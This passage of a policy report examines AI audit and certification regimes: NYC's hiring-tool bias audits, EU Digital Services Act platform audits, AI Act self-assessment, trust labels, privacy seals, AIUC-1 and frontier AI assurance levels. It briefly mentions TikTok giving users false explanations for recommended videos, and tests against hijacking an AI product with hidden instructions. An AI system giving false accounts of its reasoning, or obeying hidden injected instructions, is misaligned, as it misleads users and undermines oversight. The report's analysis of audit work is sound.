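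The department was never well equipped for the task. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. Mayuga also said there had been few complaints and promised to continue an "education-first approach". The test calls suggest that the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

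Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller disagreed and found that DCWP could look for violations but rarely did. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included tracking complaints properly, monitoring whether employers renew their audits each year, and asking for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to search for violations nobody had reported, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

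A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took a tougher line on enforcement in 2026. In May, he told the council that the department was authorised to employ 561 people, more than ever before, but had only 409 in post (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). His testimony lists actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, employment agencies and a used car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advised clients in a November note, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), to list their automated hiring tools because they should expect more aggressive enforcement. The department now has more capacity to enforce Local Law 144, but it has not yet shown that it will make the law a priority.

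### Bad audits or a bad mandate

Opponents of compulsory audits argue that a company can satisfy or avoid the requirement without changing its conduct. New York's law is good evidence for this. An employer can publish a disparity and ignore it, choose a form of audit that conceals it, or avoid the audit by giving the software slightly less weight. Wright and colleagues concluded that the law makes it impossible to know whether discrimination has gone up or down.

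The law may have had some effect inside companies. To get an audit, an employer has to collect data on its hiring, and its managers may then discuss what the software does and whether they need it. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to bring about change in this way. Their main evidence is one employer that said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. Dropping the tools removes the risk of biased software, but the people who now do the screening may be more or less biased than the software was, and nobody has to audit them.

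This case is weaker evidence that audits themselves are useless. If the people Groves and colleagues interviewed are right, auditors often found disparities, even with a crude measure. The findings then had no effect because employers could keep them private and did not have to respond, and the regulator rarely checked. *Gender Shades* got results with an equally simple comparison, but the researchers chose the companies and published the findings themselves.

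Simple amendments could address some of the law's weaknesses. Wright and colleagues recommend that it cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight employers say they give the result, and that employers file their audits in a standard format in one public register, so that researchers could track the results over time. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, but this would help only with a better measure. Under the median method, the software that sent 142 men and six women to interview would pass with a perfect score. Protecting employers from lawsuits over the results they publish would give them less reason to hide bad ones, but it could also deprive rejected applicants of evidence they need in court.

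However, other governments may not avoid New York's difficulties through better drafting alone. DCWP changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus" after employers, vendors, law firms and campaigners commented on its first draft. Other governments that propose an audit law will hear from similar businesses, which have the same reasons to want a narrow definition and few consequences. The evidence from New York counts strongly against a mandate with narrow criteria, wide discretion for employers and weak enforcement. It leaves open whether compulsory audits work better under a regulator that supervises them closely and can impose large fines, as the European Commission can under the EU's law on large online platforms.

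## The European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms

Enforcement was weak in New York, but the European Union requires yearly audits under a much more powerful regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms and search engines. It can fine them up to 6 percent of their yearly worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

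The audit requirement applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Amazon's store. These services rely heavily on recommender systems, AI models that choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services as a search engine, so OpenAI will also have to pay for yearly audits. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties for listed services, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

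### Rules for auditors and platforms

Under Article 37 of the Act, each platform hires and pays an outside firm to check whether it has met its duties. Some duties are specific, such as telling users why the platform removed their post. Others are very broad, such as the duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections or public health.

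Under the independence rules described in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), an audit firm must have relevant expertise, cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Zornetta also says the firm cannot have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, but the Act's text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, bans only services related to the matters under audit. Similar safeguards did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already did business with the platforms they audited.

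The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data. It can remove confidential information from the published report, but secrecy must not hinder the audit.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules for the audits. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two standard levels. Their opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and they can decline to conclude if they lack evidence. An opinion that is not fully positive must include specific recommendations. The platform then has a month to respond in an "audit implementation report", and can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. It must publish the audit within three months of completion, and the Commission may use the results in its supervision, according to an official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's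 legal database.

### Three rounds of results

The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024. The accounting firms Ernst & Young (EY), Deloitte and KPMG produced 17 of them, as Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which also sells bias audits of hiring software, audited Wikipedia.

The most complete counts come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers the 23 reports published in 2025 and compares them with the first round. The table gives the percentage of each kind of opinion.

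| Opinion | All duties, 2024 | All duties, 2025 | Assessing systemic risks, 2025 | Reducing systemic risks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72 | 79 | 32 | 30 |
| Positive with comments | 17 | 15 | 45 | 43 |
| Negative | 11 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| No conclusion | Not counted | Not counted | 18 | 17 |

The improvement between the two years is hard to interpret. Four of the platforms in the 2025 figures had never been audited before. The totals for all duties also leave out cases where the auditor reached no conclusion, so a platform's results appear to improve if its auditor reaches no conclusion where it previously gave a negative opinion. KPMG audits some of these platforms and has an interest in the system looking useful.

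Overall opinions are even less informative. In 2025, 19 of the 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion, but only 6 percent of the opinions on individual duties were negative. X received a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open, although none of its opinions on individual duties were negative.

Some platforms seem to have responded to their auditors. In 2024 auditors often criticised the lack of a formal process for assessing systemic risks, and by 2025 most platforms had one. Negative opinions on the recommender system rules, which had made up 13 to 25 percent of the total depending on the rule, disappeared. But the share of negative opinions rose from 15 to 43 percent on the basic duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal. KPMG also found little evidence that platforms' fixes to content moderation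 would last.

Other platforms openly refused to change. By 1 December 2026, with some third-round reports still unpublished, Pornhub had again declined to verify the age of all its users, arguing that age checks would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. They also report that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Auditors therefore have a clearer standard for this duty than they had in the first round.

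### What the auditors left out

Auditors often gave no opinion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 such gaps in EY's audit of Facebook and six in KPMG's audit of TikTok. EY explained that the Commission might have significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group of accounting firms had recommended this approach, and Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

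Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows such gaps, and points out that an audit should matter most where a regulator already suspects a breach. The auditors' argument is a reason to withhold a positive opinion, because it is hard to be reasonably sure that a platform complies when the Commission may hold evidence that it does not. But an auditor who finds clear evidence of a breach can still report it.

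The audits also provide little information about the AI itself. In the YouTube audit, EY expressly gave no opinion "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in theirs. The good results on recommender systems therefore mostly mean that platforms described the main factors behind their recommendations and offered a version that does not profile users. These results don't show whether the systems promote harmful material.

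Auditors sometimes let the platform decide what the law means. Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY would not interpret the law. The Act requires Facebook to handle certain complaints without undue delay, and EY used Facebook's own definition of that, 72 hours. Facebook also decided that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block. These definitions may be reasonable, and the public would probably not know about them without the audits. But if an auditor never questions them, the audit only shows that Facebook followed its own interpretation of the law.

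Auditors also interpreted the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked compliance with the rule that platforms must let influencers label paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors disagreed about what the rule required and some checked more rigorously than others.

Auditors could learn more by testing the platforms as users experience them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It recommends creating simulated users and recording what the recommender system shows them. It cites a study in which some accounts never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it showed them by saying the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor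 who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would not have found that these were false.

### Auditors' opinions beside the Commission's findings

By July 2026 the Commission had fined three platforms under the Act. Two of them, X and the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress, had published audits that covered some of the duties they were fined for breaching.

| Platform and duty | Auditor's opinion in 2024 | Commission's position |
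|---|---|---|
| X: giving researchers access to public data | Complied | Breach (December 2025) |
| X: assessing and reducing systemic risks | Negative on two central duties | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| AliExpress: assessing and reducing systemic risks | No opinion | Breach (July 2026) |

The clearest disagreement between an auditor and the Commission is over researchers' access to X. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) covers the year to 23 August 2024. As Zornetta recounts, FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X gave researchers the access the law requires. Six weeks before FTI finished, the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary conclusion. It criticised X for defining eligible researchers too narrowly, handling applications poorly, setting low limits on data and forbidding researchers to collect public data themselves. The European Commission's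 *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) confirmed this breach and two others, and imposed a €120 million fine for all three. X had also used the audit's conclusions to defend its public archive of advertisements, but the Commission found a breach there too.

FTI was much more critical of how X handled systemic risks. X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never gave it to FTI. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give any platform a negative opinion on its systemic risk duties. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

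X then hired another firm, BDO. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so it did not repeat the earlier negative opinions, even though X had refused to make the changes FTI wanted. Albert suspects that X wanted a more lenient auditor. X's motive is unproven, and the Act allows platforms to change auditors, which can help independence. But a platform has little to fear from a negative audit if it can replace the auditor with one likely to give no conclusion.

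KPMG's 2024 audit of AliExpress gave no opinion on the systemic risk duties because the Commission was investigating them, but it did recommend a clearer policy on when to carry out extra risk assessments. In 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods on its site (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The failures involved too few staff and the effects of its recommender and advertising systems, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not reflect the company's improvements (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026). The fine covered conduct until at least June 2025, so some of the failures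 may have begun after the audit.

The third company, the online marketplace Temu, had not published an audit by December 2025, so there was no auditor's opinion to compare. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

The Commission and the auditors apply different standards, so a disagreement does not prove that the auditor was careless. The Commission has to prove a breach of the law and defend its decision in court if the company appeals. An auditor gives a professional opinion on one year's evidence, often before anyone has settled what the law requires. The type of evidence also mattered in the dispute over X, where FTI relied on X's internal processes and the Commission looked at the obstacles researchers faced when they applied for data. The Commission's evidence was more directly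 related to the rule's purpose, which is to give researchers access to the data.

Agreement between the auditors and the Commission would not prove much either. If the Commission eventually finds that X mishandled systemic risks, FTI will look perceptive, but the Commission publicly opened its investigation in December 2023, before FTI started work. The AliExpress investigation also began before the first audit was complete, so neither audit can have prompted the Commission's investigation.

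These cases cannot show how often auditors are wrong, because the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects. Auditors also withhold opinions during investigations, which makes the error rate harder to find because those opinions can't later be compared with the Commission's findings. The Commission could get a better estimate by rechecking a random sample of positive opinions, as the economists did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

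The audits have been more useful on narrower questions. Zornetta found that auditors in the first round identified material errors in nearly every platform's transparency reports. An auditor can compare a published figure with the company's records, which is much easier than deciding whether a recommender system endangers elections.

### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires less outside checking than the DSA. Providers of most "high-risk" AI systems, including software that screens job applicants, may assess their own compliance. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. A hiring tool that needs an independent audit in New York can therefore go on sale in the EU without one. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such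 as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Developers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties, and can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to let outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, with exceptions, such as when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The evaluators do not have to audit the company's internal controls.

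While the EU was still drafting the code, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that outside assessment should be the default before a model's release. Companies that test their own models have wide discretion over the methods and could choose ones that give a favourable result. EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers. Small companies that build products on these models would also benefit from outside assessment, because they have too little bargaining power to demand evidence of safety from a large developer.

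Soder and Oueslati also cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings against relying on internal checks. These examples do not help their case much, because both companies also had outside auditors. The argument about discretion is stronger, but it applies equally to outside assessors if the developer chooses them and nobody has set clear criteria.

Industry representatives opposed compulsory outside assessment. Their concerns include the cost, delays to releases, and the risk that outsiders will leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Soder and Oueslati reply that assessment costs little compared with the millions or billions that large developers spend on training. They also expect prices to fall for smaller developers as the market for assessors grows. Their reply is convincing for the largest companies, but a small developer would have to pay before prices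 fell, and lower prices would not prevent delays.

The DSA addresses the concern about secrets by letting auditors see confidential material that the platform then leaves out of the published report. But companies and auditors can withhold too much. FTI Consulting, for example, removed its auditors' names from the public version of the X audit. It also declined to attach the documents proving its expertise, offering to share them in confidence with interested parties who asked in writing.

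## Certificates, labels and consumer trust

Most customers will never read an audit report, but they may notice a certificate or label on a product. Consumers benefit from a label only if it makes them trust the product more and the product deserves that trust. Experiments have tested whether AI labels increase trust. Evidence on whether labelled products deserve more trust comes from an older business, the sale of privacy seals to websites.

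### How people react to AI labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of reactions to the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss seal. To get the label, a company requests an audit of its digital product against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee checks the auditors' report, and the company must fix any faults. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

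The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss adults, a sample that matched the population by age and gender. Each survey respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or approving a loan). They rated both from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again as if each system had earned it.

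| Average rating out of 100 | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes AI | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes AI | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low-stakes AI | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes AI | 72 | 76 |

The label made the most difference for high-stakes uses. Even so, people trusted high-stakes AI with the label less than low-stakes AI without it. The true effect may be smaller than these figures, because everyone rated the unlabelled version first and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The study had no second group that gave two ratings without seeing a label, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the label itself. The foundation behind the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, although the researchers say they designed and analysed the study independently.

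In the survey, 81 percent preferred AI with a label, but only 55 percent agreed that this label addressed their concerns about AI. Interviewees pointed out that it did not show how often a system gave the right answer, and some feared it would encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees thought the criteria for "fair user interaction" matched what they expected from the name.

When asked who should award such a label, 49 percent of survey respondents chose the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organisation and 5 percent a company. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found more divided opinions in its interviews, with some interviewees preferring that companies certify themselves.

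A later experiment, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), avoided the before-and-after problem by mixing labelled and unlabelled products. In it, 100 people in Germany and Austria saw pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some of the products carried a traffic-light label that rated them as low, intermediate or high on seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. The higher the rating, the more people trusted the product, intended to use it and said they would pay for it. They rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow (intermediate) label.

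The products were fictional, so Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random and did not explain what each level required. The labels changed people's opinions even though they contained no real information about the products. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the labels, although Pfeuffer treats this result with caution. Pfeuffer concludes that the law should require labels with several levels, so that buyers no longer have to guess about unlabelled products. This makes sense if the assessors are careful, but a favourable label from a careless assessor would probably be just as persuasive.

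Both experiments measured what people said about imaginary situations, not what they bought or used. They provide fairly good evidence that a label modestly raises stated trust, which would also make labels attractive to vendors with poor products.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the late 1990s, an organisation called TRUSTe began certifying websites that met its privacy rules. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year and could display its seal where visitors registered or paid. Microsoft and eBay both used it.

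Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites with automated tests. Its software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It used a virtual computer to install the programs a site offered and scan for spyware. It also checked for scams, security attacks, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

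Edelman applied these ratings to about half a million of the most popular websites. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5 percent) of the 528,457 without one. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. They were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman took account of each site's popularity and type. The pattern also held among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail the tests.

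TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that about 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. This may well be true, and it is some evidence that audits improve the companies that apply, but a site can improve and still be worse than average.

A better objection to Edelman's study is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as the software a site offered and the number of emails it sent. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts and had a privacy policy that let it share visitors' email addresses. When a tester gave it an address, 485 emails arrived in a week. The study is therefore a poor test of whether TRUSTe applied its own rules properly, but a much better test of whether the seal should have made visitors feel safer, because few of them would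 have known what the rules left out. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

TRUSTe also did little to enforce its rules. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It withdrew only two certificates in ten years. Edelman argues that a certifier has little reason to be strict when the sites it certifies pay its fees. Among all the sites on TRUSTe's membership lists, the untrustworthy share rose from 1.8 percent in January 2000 to 3.4 percent in January 2006. This trend is uncertain because Edelman had no old safety ratings and assumed each site had always been as trustworthy as it was at the time of the study.

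A rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to join a local Better Business Bureau and pass a more detailed evaluation. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample (1 percent) were untrustworthy. Edelman suggests that stricter checks explain the difference, but three sites are too few to be sure. The seal's apparent advantage was not statistically significant, and the estimate was in the opposite direction among sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The seal also struggled commercially, with a backlog of applications and only 631 certificates issued by the time it closed to new applicants.

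### What a certificate should be worth to a buyer

Edelman's argument relies on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. The rule implies that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if sound vendors are more likely to have one than unsound vendors. The size of the increase depends on how strict the auditor is and which vendors apply.

Suppose 1,400 of 2,000 AI vendors are sound, so a buyer who picks one at random has a 70 percent chance of getting a sound one. All 2,000 apply for a certificate. A lenient auditor passes 95 percent of the sound vendors (1,330) and 60 percent of the unsound ones (360). Of the 1,690 certified vendors, 1,330 are sound, so the certificate raises the buyer's confidence from 70 to about 79 percent. If a stricter auditor passed the same number of sound vendors but only 10 percent of the unsound ones (60), the buyer's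 confidence would rise to about 96 percent.

But unsound vendors may be more eager to apply, because they have more trouble winning customers in other ways. Suppose they all apply, but only half of the sound vendors do. The lenient auditor then certifies 665 sound vendors and 360 unsound ones, so only about 65 percent of certified vendors are sound. The table also shows the chance that a vendor without a certificate is sound.

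| Situation | Certified vendors that are sound (percent) | Uncertified vendors that are sound (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient auditor, all vendors apply | 79 | 23 |
| Strict auditor, all vendors apply | 96 | 11 |
| Lenient auditor, unsound vendors apply twice as often | 65 | 75 |
| Strict auditor, unsound vendors apply twice as often | 92 | 58 |

If the auditor is lenient and unsound vendors are especially keen to apply, a buyer would do better to choose a vendor without a certificate, as with the TRUSTe seal. At these pass rates, the lenient certificate becomes a bad sign once unsound vendors apply more than about 1.6 times as often as sound ones, compared with 9.5 times for the strict certificate. Strictness therefore matters even more when certification is voluntary.

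A missing certificate is also harder to interpret under a voluntary scheme, because many sound vendors never apply. If every vendor has to apply, most of those without a certificate have failed. Scharowski and colleagues likewise note that a missing label does not show whether a product failed an audit or was never audited. Job seekers in New York had a similar problem when they found no bias audit on an employer's website. A certifier could publish the names of applicants that failed, but this would discourage the companies that pay its fees from applying.

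Buyers do not know the pass rates, and the share of applicants that fail is a poor substitute. If 30 percent of TRUSTe's applicants had been unsound, a failure rate of 12 percent would mean that it passed at least 60 percent of the unsound ones. If only 5 percent had been unsound, TRUSTe could have rejected all of them with the same failure rate. Somebody has to retest a sample of certified products, preferably alongside uncertified ones, to learn how strict a certifier is.

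### The certificates now on sale

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A certifier checks whether a company has the policies, procedures and responsible staff that the standard requires. EY's *AI assessments*, a policy paper published in 2025 with two accounting bodies, describes this as a check on governance that can also count as a check on conformity with a standard. The certificate does not show how accurate a model is or whether a product is safe. A company with good procedures is probably more likely to notice faults, but a buyer cannot tell from the certificate how many faults remain.

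A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers and includes rules on impartiality. National accreditation bodies decide which certifiers to approve. The American body, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own accreditation in May 2025. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that the accounting firm Aprio has since been accredited too. Accreditation gives buyers some protection against incompetent or openly biased certifiers, but it does not assess any AI product.

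Accreditation also does not remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own certifier. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor's independence on a four-step scale. A separate firm paid by the company ranks above the company's own team but below an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would also grade whether the auditee could have altered the evidence, and whether an auditor that uses AI relies on the same underlying model as the system it checks. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults. An audit's overall grade would be the lowest of the three grades. The scheme would give buyers more information than the word "independent" does, but they accept that an audit could get a high grade even if the auditor asked the wrong questions.

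Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which is based on criteria from the AICPA, an accountants' institute. An independent accountant examines the supplier's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to accountants' comments to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA. For a Type II report, the more demanding version, the accountant tests both the design of the controls and whether they worked over a period of time. A bank that buys a chatbot could learn from the report whether the supplier restricts access to customer data, but not whether the chatbot gives customers bad advice.

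The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and opened a public consultation in October 2026, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

The AICPA has also joined with a private company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), to offer a broader check. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The check combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, the company's standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Desai, whose firm Schellman audits against AIUC-1, the technical testing includes a retest every quarter.

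The two parts work well together, because an accountant can check whether staff followed the controls while technical testers find out what the agent does. Quarterly tests are also much better suited than the Swiss label's two audits in three years to products that change every few months. But the joint offering dates only from October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether agents that pass cause fewer problems.

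In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that its AI product aIQ Capture had earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 tests. These covered false statements, unsafe content and attempts to hijack the system with hidden instructions, among other things. If all 900 tests had been random samples of normal use and the product had passed every one, we could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below about 1 in 300. The evidence on any single kind of failure would be weaker, because only some of the tests covered it. A buyer therefore needs to know how many tests of each kind were run and how many the product failed, as well as the total.

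AIUC sells insurance for AI agents as well as certification and auditing, according to Schellman. Selling insurance could make it either stricter or more lenient as a certifier. If it insures the agents it certifies, it loses money when they fail, so it has a reason to certify carefully. TRUSTe never had that reason, and its terms even forbade visitors to rely on its certificates. But AIUC also earns money from each certificate and policy it sells, and it could charge a risky customer a higher premium instead of refusing them. Insurance is also more likely to make AIUC careful about failures that lead to claims than about harm to people who never find out why a system treated them badly.

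### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to appear safer than one is, and it does not require a false statement. KPMG announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification. The announcement names the certified product, so a careful reader will not be misled. But someone who hears only that KPMG is certified may assume that testers have examined all of its AI.

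When a company advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate beside a product, customers may mistake approval of the company's procedures for approval of the product. Companies can also choose a certifier known to be lenient, or pay for an audit so narrow that they are bound to pass.

Some companies go further and use a mark they have not earned. Scharowski and colleagues point to the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU requirements, but which also appears on some products that do not. Other organisations responded by introducing extra quality labels, which confused consumers further. One interviewee complained that there were already about 20 labels for organic food and that shoppers could hardly tell them apart. If AI certificates multiply in the same way, vendors will find it easier to pick an undemanding one without buyers noticing.

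Desai recommends that reports state clearly what the assessors examined and left out. Desai also recommends that assessors disclose their business ties to the company before they start, and that an independent reviewer check the quality of their work. These measures would help consumers, who see only the seal, less than corporate customers with staff who read such reports.

Edelman's proposals would put more pressure on certifiers. Regulators could publish consumer complaints about certified companies, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Courts could hold certifiers liable for failing to take reasonable care. Liability would help consumers who never read a report, because it would make careless certificates expensive to issue. It would also raise the price of certification, and certifiers might turn away new or unusual products that are hard to assess.

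### Should AI assurance become a profession?

Accountants argue that they have the right skills for this work. EY's paper distinguishes assessments of governance, of conformity with laws and standards, and of an AI system's performance. EY says that careful, independent assessments can build confidence in AI, and encourages companies to consider them even when the law doesn't require them. It acknowledges that unclear terms, poorly defined methods and a need for qualified assessors could make assessments less effective. It also asks governments to correct "expectation gaps", where people think an assessment covers more than it does.

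Much of this is sensible, but the paper has more evidence that people are worried about AI than that assessments make it safer. It cites an EY survey in which 58 percent of people were concerned that organisations do not hold themselves accountable for harmful uses of AI, and a count of harmful AI incidents that rose from 32 a month in November 2022 to 614 in January 2025. These figures suggest that people want reassurance, but they do not show that an accountant's report would have prevented any of the incidents.

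The accounting profession also stands to gain from AI auditing. The foreword by EY's head of assurance promotes the firm's AI assessments, and the head of the International Federation of Accountants writes in the same report that accountants are already equipped to evaluate systems. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes another report from the profession, which calls accountants ideally positioned for the work. PwC already sells a service called Assurance for AI.

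Accountants know how to test controls, document evidence and report a conclusion in a standard form, and they work under established rules on independence. This experience makes them well suited to examining a company's governance, but it does not qualify them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Desai similarly thinks that AI assurance needs technical evaluators as well as people trained in auditing, because neither group can assess everything.

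*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) considers whether AI assurance should become a profession with its own training, qualifications and code of conduct. They wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The study draws on interviews with 15 people who worked in assurance, model evaluation, technical standards or training.

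The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each was needed and how to apply it. Some wanted technical standards to make the work more consistent, while others had found that standards narrowed what they examined. They also disagreed about who should award qualifications. Groves and colleagues conclude that qualifications are "not a silver bullet". They recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, because someone who assesses AI in banking needs different knowledge from someone who assesses social media.

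This study is more cautious than EY's paper, and neither organisation behind it is an audit firm. But many of the interviewees work in the field and could benefit if clients had to hire qualified professionals. Fifteen interviews can show what practitioners disagree about, but not whether qualified assessors do better work. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in an AI system and asking qualified and unqualified assessors to examine it.

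There is still a good case for minimum qualifications, because without them two companies can both claim an independent assessment even if only one hired competent assessors. Desai criticises the White House accord of September 2026 for leaving these qualifications undefined. Groves and colleagues also want the field to develop strong ethical norms, which matter because a qualified assessor can still choose to please the client, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. A professional body for AI assurance would therefore need to check its members' work and be willing to expel those who passed products they should have failed.

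## A proposal for levels of assurance in frontier AI audits

A customer who sees a certificate or audit report usually cannot tell how much the auditor examined and how much they accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

The proposal came out in January 2026 to coincide with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, founded the non-profit to promote outside audits and help set standards for them. AVERI does not carry out audits itself. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.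 Its funders include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, also donated.

The paper's authors include two AIUC employees and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models. Many of the authors would therefore gain if developers had to buy audits, but they are frank about what audits would miss.

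### Why published information is not enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot judge safety from the test results and safety policies that frontier developers already publish alone. Some details have to stay secret because they would help attackers get around a model's safeguards, and others make sense only to experts. Companies may also use their most dangerous systems only internally, where no customer can test them. They propose that an auditor see the private material and publish a conclusion. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company, so the proposal works only if the auditor is competent and independent.

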